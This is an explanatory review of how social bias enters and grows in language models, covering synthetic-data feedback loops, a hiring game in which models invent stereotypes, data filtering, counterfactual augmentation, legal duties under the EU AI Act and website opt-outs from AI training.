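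However, all the real articles in this set-up were centre-leaning, so the model moved towards its human corpus and never became more skewed than that corpus. The result is good evidence that keeping skewed human text preserves the skew, but much weaker evidence that bias growth is a separate process.

The study's other argument concerns GPT-2's neurons, the small units that make up the network. The researchers compared 66 fine-tuned versions of the model to find neurons whose weights changed along with bias or quality. Of 9,216 neurons, 3,243 tracked bias, 1,033 tracked quality and 389 tracked both. Two unrelated sets of those sizes would share about 364 neurons by chance, so the overlap fits the idea that bias and quality change through separate processes. A second test, which used the neurons' activity instead of their weights, linked 3,062 neurons to bias but only two to quality. About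 460 neurons should pass by chance at the team's 5% threshold, so a count of two casts doubt on the test itself. The team also did not switch off any neurons to see whether the bias changed.

### Bias inheritance in fine-tuning

Developers are most likely to use large shares of synthetic text in post-training. *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a model for a specific culture whose fine-tuning data were more than half synthetic. The paper uses "bias inheritance" to mean that a model passes on, and perhaps strengthens, its biases when developers fine-tune on its text.

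The main tests used Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. In the gender tests, the researchers fine-tuned it on short biographies of people in six professions, replacing up to half of the real biographies with ones the model had written. The model then guessed professions from new biographies, recommended salaries and chose between job candidates.

Synthetic text raised the recommended salaries for both sexes, but men's more. Its effect on guessing professions from biographies was less clear. Accuracy rose for men's biographies and fell for women's, which narrowed the gap between the sexes because the model was better at women's biographies both before and after. Li and colleagues nevertheless present the change as harm to a minority group.

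The researchers also repeated the process for five rounds, each with half real and half synthetic text. Recommended pay rose for men and fell for women, though only by a few thousand dollars. The model chose Spanish names for jobs increasingly often and Arabic names less often. Accuracy at guessing professions fell for everyone.

The prompts for these five rounds asked for a biography of a dentist, for example, without mentioning gender. Llama wrote more biographies of women than of men for every profession except architect. The pay gap then moved in favour of men, although a developer who counted the women in this text would have expected the next model to favour women. Word counts had also failed to explain the shift in OLMo 3 after fine-tuning. The single skew in the formula leaves out what a text implies about the people in it, which may matter more than how many of them are women.

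GPT-4o mini moved in the opposite direction to Llama. When synthetic biographies replaced half of its fine-tuning data, it recommended higher salaries for women and lower ones for men. It had already chosen women for jobs in most cases, and now it picked men even less often. Li and colleagues suggest that earlier post-training had made the model favour under-represented groups and that its own text reinforced this. If so, training a model on its own text strengthens its existing bias even when that bias runs against the traditional stereotype.

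None of the three remedies tested worked in every case. Putting a warning about possible bias before each synthetic text helped more with gender bias than with cultural bias. Replacing words such as "Arabic" with a blank worked best when only 5% of the text was synthetic. The third remedy penalised the model when its internal representations of synthetic and real text differed on average, and worked better on broad tasks such as classification than on choosing candidates. Developers may be reluctant to give up synthetic text, because small amounts improved performance on tasks less directly related to bias, such as detecting spam.

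### From closed loops to the web

These experiments are more extreme than ordinary training. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and in the basic version of the loop, each generation's text replaced all earlier text. On the web, old human text remains available, much like the remedy of keeping all earlier data. People also choose which model outputs to publish and often edit them. A web corpus mixes text from many models, so opposite leans like those of Llama and GPT-4o mini would partly cancel.

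Combining text from many models would not cancel out the biases they share, so the stereotypes that Le Jeune and colleagues found in many models are the most likely to build up in a common corpus. The average share of synthetic text can also be misleading, because a corpus with little of it overall may have a high share on topics that people seldom write about.

The studies therefore seem to be a better guide to the direction of the risk than to its size. A large stock of human text should keep the web loop far from runaway growth, while fine-tuning a model on its own output is closer to the laboratory conditions. Neither study estimates k for a current model, and the GPT-2 and Llama results differ too much to give a common value.

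Human writing about bias might have a similar effect. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) gave ChatGPT-4o and Qwen reports of what other people had done in economic choices. The models tended to follow the crowd even when the reports clearly revealed nothing about people's preferences. Yechiam and Tarabeih infer that scientific papers about biases can become self-fulfilling prophecies for models. That is plausible, but these experiments placed the reports in prompts, and the same reports may affect a model differently in training.

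### A hiring game with invented groups

The second loop can produce a preconception that no one has written down. *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with a game that psychologists designed for people. The model acts as a hiring consultant in a fictional city whose residents belong to four invented groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. In each of 40 rounds, it fills a job by choosing among four applicants, one from each group, and learns whether the hire succeeded. It is told to make as many good hires as possible. Every applicant has a 90% chance of success in every job, but the model doesn't know this.

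The 20 jobs fall into four types, represented by doctors, lawyers, childcare aides and janitors. Wu and colleagues measured how unevenly each group ended up across the types:

stratification = 2 − average over groups of H, where H = −Σ pⱼ log₂ pⱼ

Here pⱼ is the share of a group's hires that went to job type j. The index runs from 0, when every group is spread evenly over the four job types (H = 2), to 2, when each group is confined to one type (H = 0). Random choices score about 0.25 because 40 hires are too few to come out perfectly even.

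| Who made the choices | Stratification |
|---|---|
| Random assignment | 0.25 |
| People | 0.84 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, reasoning step by step | 0.89 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, answering directly | 1.79 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 |

The models that were then the most advanced in their families averaged 1.39, well above the score for people. Newer and larger models also sorted the groups more than their predecessors did. Claude Sonnet 4 scored more than eight times as high as Claude 3 Haiku, whose score was about what random choice would produce. Models that did better on BBQ, the test of stereotyped guesses, tended to do worse on this measure, so a good score on a standard bias test is no evidence that a model lacks this kind of bias.

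*Your AI Bosses Are Still Prejudiced* (Guo and Xu, 2025) reports a similar result from a simulated workplace, where AI agents started from neutral conditions but developed stereotypes as they interacted.

### How an early success becomes a rule

This can happen without any prejudice at the start. Suppose a decision-maker estimates each group's chance of success in a type of job as (successes + 1) / (attempts + 2). Before any hires, the estimate for every group is 1/2. If the first janitor is a Weki and succeeds, the estimate for Wekis rises to 2/3 while the others stay at 1/2, so the decision-maker's best choice for the next janitor is another Weki. Each further success raises the estimate for Wekis again. If the first Tufa janitor fails, the estimate for Tufas drops to 1/3, and they may never get another chance to correct it.

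The decision-maker correctly learns that Wekis make good janitors but never learns that everyone else does too. People in the original experiment also came to see some groups as more competent or trustworthy than others. Wu and colleagues attribute the effect in both people and models to too little exploration, meaning that both seldom try options with unknown results. They suggest that stronger models sort more because these models draw firmer conclusions from past results.

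Every choice in this game had the same 90% chance of success, so sorting the groups into different jobs did not make a good hire less likely. Avoiding it would not have improved the results of a model told only to maximise good hires, but the sorting would harm a Weki who wanted to be a doctor.

In a version where the groups really did differ, each group was best at one type of job, with success rates from 75% to 90%. After 40 rounds, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash named the best group only 26.3% of the time, barely better than guessing. This result is less informative than it looks, because even a model that tried every group equally often would have seen each one only two or three times per job type, too few to detect such small differences. Doubling the number of rounds didn't help, but that still allows only five tries per group for each job type.

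Wu and colleagues also checked whether the models already had associations with the invented names. For most models, the group that got the good jobs changed from one run to the next, as it did with people, which suggests that they learned the pattern during the game. Claude Sonnet 4 without step-by-step reasoning was a partial exception, because its pattern was more consistent across runs. It also had the highest score, 0.23, in a test of first choices only. Random choice would score about 0.02 with the 400 hires in this test, but the researchers compare Claude's score with 0.25, which is the random score for 40 hires. Some of Claude's sorting may therefore come from an existing bias, such as a preference for certain names or for their order in the prompt.

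### What reduced the sorting

Most of the remedies in the study helped only a little or only under artificial conditions.

| Change to the game | Effect on stratification |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | Small reductions, often not statistically significant |
| Higher temperature (1.5) | A significant fall in one of four models, to 0.91 |
| Success rate of 10% for everyone | Llama 4 Maverick at 0.31 with reasoning but 1.23 without |
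| Success rates that GPT-4o thought realistic | GPT-4o at 0.60 with reasoning and 0.82 without |
| Appeals to fairness or shared values | Partial and uneven reductions |
| A bonus for varied hiring | Almost all models below random assignment, but not Gemini |

The 10% success rate has its effect because frequent failure makes a model try other groups, but no employer would choose that remedy. The bonus changes the model's objective. It adds 1 / (1 + n) points for each hire, where n is the number of people from the same group whom the model has already hired for that type of job. After one Weki janitor, a second earns 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4 points on average, while the first janitor from any other group earns 0.9 + 1 = 1.9. Spreading hires evenly therefore earns the most points, and capable models learn to do it. The same bonus lowered the number of successful hires when the groups really did suit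 different jobs, and an employer usually can't know in advance whether they do.

More information about each candidate also reduced stratification. In a version about resettling refugees, adding age and education lowered the index of stratification by ethnic group by 0.70 on average, and adding hair colour and tattoo shape, which should be irrelevant, lowered it by 0.42. But the index covers only ethnic groups, so a model that had started sorting people by age instead would appear to have improved.

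### Preconceptions outside the corpus

*AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On* (Yildirim, 2026) cites a survey by the staffing company ManpowerGroup in which more than 90% of companies used AI in recruitment. That figure doesn't measure how many let a model choose candidates and learn from the results. The loop requires the model to have a record of its earlier decisions and feedback on them. A program that assesses each application in a fresh conversation has no such record, and employers may wait months to learn whether a hire was a good one.

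With real groups, bias from the training data combines with bias from the model's own earlier decisions. When Wu and colleagues replaced the invented groups with White, Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants and used jobs that carry racial stereotypes, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash again sorted applicants strongly by group, but now in much the same way in every run. The training data apparently shaped the models' first choices, and because nine in ten hires succeeded whoever the model picked, the feedback then seemed to confirm the stereotype.

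Less stereotyped training text could change that first choice, but it could not prevent a model from forming a new rule about Wekis after deployment. No corpus mentions Wekis, so a developer has nothing to filter or rebalance. The model would learn the rule from records of its own decisions, which the employer usually holds. An employer could clear those records between vacancies or remove group labels, although names and schools can still reveal a person's background. If a developer later trains a model on the records, the training data will include a stereotype that began with a lucky first hire.

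## What developers can change by selecting training data

Every large corpus contains sentences about nurses and engineers, and developers decide which of those sentences to train a model on. They can choose sources, filter out unwanted text, change how often different groups appear, add altered copies of sentences and write the examples for fine-tuning.

A change to the training corpus could lower a model's bias score simply by making the model worse at language. Trhlik and colleagues found that models that scored higher on tests of grammar and basic knowledge also tended to have higher bias scores, with a correlation of 0.75 across 16 standard models and 0.83 across nine small ones. A convincing experiment therefore needs a control that changes just as much text but leaves the suspected cause of bias unchanged.

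### Choosing sources

Large corpora often start from Common Crawl, a regularly updated copy of much of the public web. Google built C4, the corpus for its T5 model, from the English pages in the April 2019 copy. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) estimated that servers in the United States hosted 51.3% of C4's 365 million pages. India had 3.4% as many pages as the United States, and Nigeria had 0.03% as many, although both countries have tens of millions of English speakers. These figures are rough because many websites are hosted abroad.

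Sources also differ in how they write about groups. In C4 paragraphs mentioning Jewish people, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words were positive, compared with 65.7% in paragraphs mentioning Arab people. The gap was 4.5 points in New York Times articles and zero in Al Jazeera articles. A question-answering model built on T5 also tended to favor the Jewish person when it had to choose between a Jewish and an Arab person. A developer could try to narrow the gap by using more text from Al Jazeera, but Dodge and colleagues did not train a model on a different mixture. They also doubt that choosing websites could control many kinds of bias at once, since a source that is balanced about one group may be skewed about another.

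How harmless a source seems is a poor guide to how toxic its text is. The small corpus that Trhlik and colleagues used consists largely of children's books, subtitles and speech addressed to children, yet classifiers marked 3.12% of its sentences as toxic, compared with 0.95% for a corpus of Wikipedia articles and books.

Dropping the sources that contribute most to harmful output also makes models perform worse. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each, varying the age, sources and filtering of the text. Books and varied web pages improved the models most but also contributed most to toxic output, meaning text that a classifier scores as profane, insulting, threatening or sexually explicit. The best-performing models used every available source.

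### Filtering for quality or toxicity

A quality filter compares each page with text that the developer considers good, such as Wikipedia, and discards pages that look too different. A toxicity filter discards text that contains a word on a blocklist or that a classifier scores as abusive. Longpre and colleagues found that quality filtering improved the models' performance, even though it left less training text, but also made their output more toxic. They also found that toxicity filtering reduced both the toxicity of the output and the models' capability.

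Quality filters don't target toxicity, so training on the text they select can make a model more toxic. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, ran seven filters over five samples of about 100,000 web pages each. A quality filter modelled on Wikipedia kept 85% of all sentences, but at least 90% of those that other filters had flagged as harmful. A filter modelled on pages that Reddit users had recommended kept 55% of all sentences and 69% of the flagged ones, which raised the flagged sentences' share of the remaining text by about a quarter.

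Removing toxic text from training data can reduce stereotyping as well as insults. When Trhlik and colleagues removed the 3.4% of sentences that were toxic or hateful, their small model's bias score fell substantially. Removing the same number of harmless sentences hurt performance equally but reduced bias less, so having less text doesn't fully explain the improvement. They also had Llama 3.3 70B rewrite the toxic sentences more politely. This slightly improved performance but reduced bias surprisingly little, possibly because the rewrites carried Llama's own biases.

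### What filters remove along with the abuse

The main side effect of filtering is the loss of text by and about the groups that filters are meant to protect. When Google's team built C4, it removed every page containing any word on a list of "bad" words, originally compiled to keep them out of a search engine's suggestions. Dodge and colleagues compared C4 with a version made without this step and found that the list had removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English.

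The choice of sources and the other filters, rather than the list, must account for most of the scarcity of African American English. Only 0.07% of the pages in the finished corpus were in that dialect, and restoring the 42% of pages in the dialect that the list removed would raise the share to only about 0.11%. Some of the apparent scarcity may also be a measurement error, because the program that identified dialects was trained on tweets and may miss African American English in longer texts.

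The word list removed much of what its makers intended, but it also removed pages about medicine, science, law and politics. About 31% of the excluded pages fell into largely sexual categories. The list was especially likely to remove pages that mentioned sexual orientation. In a small sample of excluded pages, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Dodge and colleagues recommend against using word lists to filter web text at all.

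Replacing the list with a classifier does not solve the problem, because classifiers learn from human labels. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) tested four ways of making GPT-2 less toxic, one of which was to fine-tune it on non-toxic comments. They measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting a text. One method that steers the model as it writes multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim". Another widened the gap between dialects as they applied it more strongly. GPT-2's perplexity was about three times higher on African American English than on White-aligned English before detoxification, and almost 400 times higher at the strongest setting.

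Xu and colleagues trace the damage to the labelled comments used by all four methods. Raters who don't know African American English often mistake it for abuse, and people who write abuse often name the group they are attacking. A classifier can therefore learn to treat the dialect, or the word "Muslim", as a sign of toxicity. These experiments altered a model that was already trained rather than its training corpus, but the classifiers that filter corpora are trained on the same kind of labels.

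Stranisci and Hardmeier used Wikidata, a public database, to look up the people named in their web samples, and counted how many mentions each filter removed. They use "post-colonial" for people from former colonies and for minorities such as African Americans. The last column, calculated from their counts, gives women's share of the remaining mentions.

| Filter | Western men removed | Western women removed | Post-colonial men removed | Post-colonial women removed | Women's share afterwards |
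|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | | | 21.5% |
| List of sexual words | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% | 21.2% |
| Toxicity classifier used for Dolma | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 21.4% |
| Quality filter based on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% | 22.1% |
| Quality filter based on Reddit links | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% | 24.7% |

Women made up barely a fifth of mentions before any filtering. The word list and the toxicity classifier removed women at about two to three times the rate of men, but they removed so few people that women's share hardly changed. The quality filters had a larger effect, and they increased women's share. For gender, the choice of filter therefore matters less than the text the developer starts with, at least for people famous enough to be in Wikidata.

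Filters that remove little text on average can still remove much of the text about particular subjects. Among Western women, the filters most often removed text about pornographic actors, which might weaken a sexualised stereotype. Other removals are mistakes. For example, one list of hateful terms flagged sentences containing "married to", one of its five most frequent matches.

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to words for gender and nationality. The list of sexual words flagged 76.8% of sentences about transgender people and 48.5% of those about cisgender people. Because the sample contained only sentences that at least one of four filters had already flagged, these rates show which filter reacts to which group, but not how much of the web's text about transgender people the filters would remove.

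In the same study, two linguistics students reviewed 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those that the filters flagged. The sample was chosen to include many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, so the students would probably have kept a smaller share of what a filter typically removes. Still, some errors were clear. For example, Dolma's classifier marked a sentence about examining a wart as toxic. Developers could find many of these errors before training by checking how often each filter flags harmless text about each group.

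### Rebalancing a corpus

Rebalancing changes how often each group appears in the training data. A developer repeats text about a group that appears too rarely or drops some text about one that appears too often. This is simple, but equal totals do not remove a stereotype. Suppose a corpus has 100 sentences about nurses, 80 about women and 20 about men, and 100 sentences about engineers, 20 about women and 80 about men. Women and men each appear in 100 sentences, but the corpus still strongly links each job to one gender.

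The developer therefore has to balance the sentences about women and men within each job. Showing the 20 sentences about women engineers four times each gives 80 about women and 80 about men. But repeating those sentences also repeats anything unusual about them. If half describe the first woman to hold some post, the model may learn that a woman engineer is remarkable. Dropping 60 of the sentences about men avoids the repetition but discards useful text.

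Developers must also decide what counts as balanced. Training data with equal numbers of male and female engineers would suit a model that writes stories, but a user who asked how many engineers are women would get a wrong answer.

### Adding counterfactual copies

In counterfactual augmentation, a program finds sentences with gendered words, swaps the gender of those words and adds the new versions to the corpus. In an example from *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models* (2025), "the guy programmed at his computer" is matched with a sentence about a woman at her computer. When every such sentence has a swapped version, "he" and "she" appear equally often with every job.

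Swapping pronouns does not change indirect cues. In the example of the nurses and engineers, suppose that 40 of the sentences about nurses and 10 of those about engineers mention ballet, and that the name Emily appears in nine sentences about nurses and one about an engineer. After the program has copied all 200 sentences with the pronouns swapped, the figures are as follows:

| Clue in the sentence | Share about nurses before | Share about nurses after |
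|---|---|---|
| "she" | 80% | 50% |
| ballet | 80% | 80% |
| Emily | 90% | 90% |

Swapping pronouns stops "she" from predicting nursing, but "ballet" and "Emily" predict it as well as before. A model trained on this corpus could still steer an applicant named Emily, or one whose résumé mentions ballet, towards nursing without relying on a pronoun. The program could also swap names, turning Emily into Daniel in half of the sentences. It can't sensibly swap hobbies, because "ballet" doesn't refer to a gender, and the link between ballet and nursing would remain in every copy. This weakness matters because the *Guilt by Association* tests found that an irrelevant object with a female association makes models more likely to call a person female.

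The best evidence that pronoun swaps nevertheless help comes from Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*. They took copies of OLMo 2 saved early in pretraining, edited the text it would train on next and resumed training. They then tested whether the model could tell whom a pronoun refers to in sentences such as one about a developer who argued with a designer because "she" disliked the design. They measured bias as the difference in accuracy between sentences that fit the stereotype and sentences that go against it.

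For each job on which the model showed bias, researchers found the documents that mentioned it and swapped the gender of pronouns that fit the stereotype. At both 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, models that resumed training on the edited text showed less bias than copies that resumed training on the original. Bias fell for jobs associated with men and for those associated with women. This is direct evidence that pronouns near a job title help cause the bias, though other parts of the text also contribute.

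The edit was stronger than ordinary balancing, because it changed every targeted pronoun to contradict the stereotype instead of adding an equal number of each kind. Nadkarni and colleagues tested the models right after a short stretch of training (150 steps for the larger model). The rest of pretraining, on unedited text, might undo the change.

Swapping works less well for characteristics other than gender. In *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025), Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues compared simple word swaps with a stricter method in which a language model checks grammar, facts and context. One person judged samples of 100 sentences, and leaving a sentence unchanged could also count as correct.

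| Characteristic | Simple swaps judged correct | Checked swaps judged correct | Fall in imbalance, simple | Fall in imbalance, checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 40% | 77% | 44% | 63% |
| Age | 23% | 78% | 85% | 6% |
| Religion | 6% | 46% | 47% | 7% |

Writers use "he" and "she" even when gender has nothing to do with the subject, so a program can often swap them safely. But they usually mention religion because it matters to the sentence. Replacing "priest" with "imam" in a sentence about Easter Mass, for example, produces nonsense. A developer who swaps terms for age or religion must therefore accept many flawed sentences or keep very few. Most successful experiments with counterfactual text concern gender, and it would be risky to expect similar results for religion.

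Bad copies can also harm the model's language. *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (2026) has a language model write richer alternatives and then filters out the ambiguous ones. In the experiments by Trhlik and colleagues, adding gender-swapped copies slowed the model's learning of some aspects of language, but it nearly caught up with longer training. Randomly swapping references to gender and race within the existing text reduced bias more, slightly improved performance and did not require a larger corpus.

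### Writing fine-tuning examples

Developers can also apply the same corrections during fine-tuning, which is cheaper than pretraining and works on a finished model. Görge and colleagues tested this on three models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They removed strong gender stereotypes from a text collection, added counterfactual sentences about women and fine-tuned each model on the result. They also fine-tuned each model on a similar amount of unaltered text, a comparison that many earlier studies had left out.

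The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B. The first column is from a test that uses sentence pairs like those Yahia and colleagues used, where 50% means no overall lean. In the other test, the model completes sentences about occupations, and 0 means an even split between women and men.

| Version of the model | Stereotyped sentence preferred | Lean in jobs associated with women | Lean in jobs associated with men |
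|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 64.1% | 0.21 towards women | 0.29 towards men |
| Unaltered text | 60.3% | 0.10 towards women | 0.30 towards men |
| Text with simple swaps | 63.1% | 0.35 towards women | 0.14 towards women |
| Text with checked swaps | 62.5% | 0.24 towards women | 0.03 towards men |

On the sentence pairs, unaltered text helped more than corrected text. Without that comparison, the corrections would have seemed to cause an improvement that fine-tuning produces anyway. The corrections did have an effect of their own on the occupation test, where checked swaps nearly removed the lean towards men. But both kinds of swap increased the lean towards women in jobs such as nursing. The swapped copies added women to every kind of job and added no men, so the model shifted towards women in all of them, much as OLMo 3 did in post-training.

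Accuracy on a test of everyday reasoning also fell from 60% to about 54% in all the fine-tuned versions. The loss was just as large with unaltered text, so the corrections did not cause it. The fine-tuning text had only 18.7 million tokens, which may be too few to override what a model learned from trillions. It also consisted of ordinary passages instead of requests and answers, so the experiment is weak evidence about the effect of carefully written examples for an assistant. The audit of OLMo 3 found that counting words in such examples may not predict their effect either.

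### Data selection or post-training

Data selection is expensive mainly because developers have to retrain a model to see the result. According to Trhlik and colleagues, pretraining BERT, a small model from 2018, takes more than 500 hours on one graphics processor, while their miniature version takes just over 30. When they applied a range of bias-reducing methods to both models, the changes in bias and performance in one closely matched those in the other (a correlation of 0.98). Developers could therefore test ideas on tiny models first. But the results may not carry over to current models, which are far larger than BERT. Llama 3 was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, more than 100,000 times as much text as the miniature model.

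Post-training costs much less per attempt than pretraining and has a large effect on what users see, but it left OLMo 3's associations between jobs and gender largely in place. Changing the pretraining text can weaken such associations, but the evidence comes from small or partly trained models and from short tests, so nobody knows how much of the benefit would remain in a finished assistant.

A company that adapts someone else's model can only change fine-tuning and later stages. For a company that pretrains its own model, random gender swaps look like the best option to test at a larger scale, because they add no text to the corpus and did not harm the small model's performance. Toxicity filters reduce some bias but need more caution, because they also reduce performance and can remove text in a dialect that is already rare. If the model had seen almost none of that dialect, later training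 would have little to build on.

### Documentation and tracing

These choices are easier to judge if developers write them down. A datasheet answers a standard set of questions about a dataset, including how its makers collected it, what it contains and what they intended it for. Web corpora are too large for anyone to describe page by page, so Dodge and colleagues propose documenting where the text came from, what it contains and what the filters excluded. Examining the excluded text revealed the loss of African American English, which nobody could have measured from the finished corpus alone.

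Stranisci and Hardmeier reviewed 55 technical reports on language models and found that detailed documentation had given way to general statements. The report on Google's Gemma, for instance, mentions rules and classifiers that remove harmful or low-quality text but does not identify them. They found no mention of filtering for harm in several other reports, including those on DeepSeek-V3 and Mixtral. Information also gets lost when developers combine hundreds of datasets into one, a problem that Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024), in *Data Authenticity, Consent, & Provenance for AI are all broken*, attribute to the lack of a common format for recording origins.

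Tracing a stereotype requires the training text itself, though a summary of it helps people ask better questions. To edit the text OLMo 2 was about to be trained on, Nadkarni and colleagues needed the full corpus, the order in which it was used and copies of the model saved during training. OLMo's developers publish all of these. With a closed model, outsiders can measure a bias but can't find the documents behind it or test whether changing them would help. Even with full access, the researchers got slightly different results when they repeated identical training runs, so one retrained model is not enough to prove a cause.

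### Legal duties

The EU's AI Act turns some of this good practice into law. Article 10 applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk, including programs that screen job applicants. Developers of these systems must use relevant and sufficiently representative data, examine it for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to prevent and correct those biases. The article places special emphasis on systems whose outputs influence their later inputs, such as a hiring model that learns from its own decisions.

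The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment, so developers need to check which date is in force before treating Article 10 as binding. They may also find it hard to know what would satisfy the article. Görge and colleagues point out that standards and codes of practice offer little concrete guidance on finding or correcting bias in text.

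Article 10 does not apply to a general-purpose language model as such. Developers of these models have the lighter duty of publishing a summary of their training content. This duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. Under the template the Commission issued in July 2025, developers must list the main datasets and the most heavily used web domains, among other things, but they don't have to report how often their filters removed text about each group.

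California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI systems to publish a general description of their training data, including its sources, whether it contains personal information or synthetic data, and how and why they cleaned or modified it. The description of cleaning could reveal that a developer used a word list. But the law requires only a summary, and a sentence as vague as the one about Gemma would give readers almost no information about who had been filtered out of the corpus.

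### Finding bias without collecting sensitive data

Checking whether a system treats groups differently requires knowing who belongs to which group. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, forbids using data about ethnicity, religion, health or sexual orientation unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. It doesn't restrict data about gender and age in this way, so gender bias is legally easier to study. This may be one reason why researchers know more about gender bias than about religious or ethnic bias.

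A narrow exception in the AI Act lets developers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. They must restrict access to it, may not pass it on and must delete it once they have corrected the bias. The Commission's November 2025 proposal would extend a similar permission to other AI systems and models.

An American case shows why developers hesitate. Xiang describes how IBM released a collection of face photographs from Flickr, with labels to help researchers check whether their systems worked equally well for different people. People sued IBM under an Illinois law on biometric data, and also sued Microsoft and Google, which had used the collection. IBM then withdrew the collection. When Xiang wrote in 2024, other collections of Flickr photographs that had not been labelled for such checks were still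 available and had drawn no lawsuits.

Research on text can sometimes avoid the problem by classifying dialect instead of race. Dodge and colleagues did this because they considered it infeasible and ethically questionable to guess the race of each page's author. Their method exposed the word list's unequal effect without labelling any individual. But it can't detect unfair treatment of Black authors who write in standard English, and an employer can't use it to find out whether a program rejects qualified Black applicants. The employer would need applicants to state their ethnicity, and Xiang notes that many people fear this information will be used against them.

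The law may also limit how a developer can close a measured gap. Xiang warns that American courts might reject corrections that use different thresholds or quotas for different groups, because the Supreme Court increasingly interprets discrimination law as forbidding any difference in treatment by race. Changing the training text may carry less legal risk, since it does not apply a different rule to any applicant.

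## What individuals can control, and what it changes

Developers can only select training data from text they can obtain, and the people who wrote that text have some control over whether developers can obtain it. The table lists the main steps a person can take today.

| Step | What it can stop | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Add a rule to a website's robots.txt file | Future training on the site by companies that obey the rule | Copies on other sites, and finished models |
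| Switch off training in an AI account | Training on later conversations | Training that has already happened |
| Object or request erasure under the GDPR | Further use of one's personal data | Text about other people |
| Ask for unlearning | Output of particular information | General associations |
| Give an assistant instructions or memories | Unwanted behaviour in one's own conversations | The model everyone else uses |

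### Signals on a website

A robots.txt file sits at the top level of a website and lists which crawlers (programs that copy web pages) may fetch which pages. An owner who doesn't want OpenAI to train on the site adds a rule that disallows GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler. Many developers start with data from Common Crawl, so the owner also needs a rule for its crawler, CCBot.

A robots.txt file is a request that a crawler can ignore. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) cites studies in which the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl obeyed it. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2026) cites research on a wider range of bots, which found that compliance falls as the rules get stricter.

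On 30 October 2026, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI each promised to honour a single robots.txt entry that refuses AI training, which is simpler than naming each company's crawler. In *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*, OpenAI calls the effort voluntary and promises it "in the coming months". Microsoft plans to start on 1 February 2027 and Google in early 2027, according to Sasson (2026), in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*. An Anthropic employee drafted the proposal, but Sasson found no commitment from Anthropic as of 30 October. TechRadar's *Google and Microsoft among those signing up to OpenAI's plan*, published on 8 November, lists Anthropic among those taking part.

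Site owners have to add the new entry themselves, since no existing rule counts as one, and should keep their old rules until the companies switch over. Google will treat the entry as a refusal of both training and "grounding", in which Gemini looks up pages while answering, so a site that opts out of training will also disappear from those answers. Microsoft will offer separate controls for training and grounding. PPC Land's *Google gives site owners a toggle to exit AI Overviews* points out that Google's existing switch for removing a site from AI answers in its search engine does not affect training.

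In the EU, these signals have some legal force. Copyright law there lets anyone copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining unless the rights holder has reserved that use, and the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to respect such reservations. The Court of Justice is considering its first case on generative AI, which a Hungarian publisher brought against Google. In November, one of the court's advisers published the *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026). According to KIberblick's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026), he considers training normally lawful if developers avoid obviously illegal sources and honour machine-readable opt-outs, including robots.txt.

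The opinion does not bind the judges, and Szpunar considers the questions about training hypothetical because nothing shows that Google trained on this publisher's articles. Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) reports that Germany's Federal Court of Justice is due to rule on 17 December in a photographer's case against the makers of a dataset of 5.85 billion captioned images. In 2024, a court in Amsterdam found that a robots.txt file excluding only certain AI crawlers was insufficient.

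### Who sets the signals

Website owners began opting out in large numbers after OpenAI published the name of its crawler in August 2023. *Consent in Crisis*, a 2024 audit by Longpre and colleagues, found restrictive robots.txt rules on 26.5% of the 2,000 sites that supplied the most text to three training corpora, but on only 3.4% of a random sample of sites. Terms of service restricted 45% of C4, compared with 5% for robots.txt.

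The law assumes that an opt-out is the rights holder's own decision. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) tested this on 3.4 million Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German websites in October 2026, by comparing each site's robots.txt file with the templates that web platforms and hosting companies write for their customers. The share of sites that opted out ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. Company defaults accounted for 78% of the Czech opt-outs and 71% of the Slovak ones, but 15% to 20% in the other three countries.

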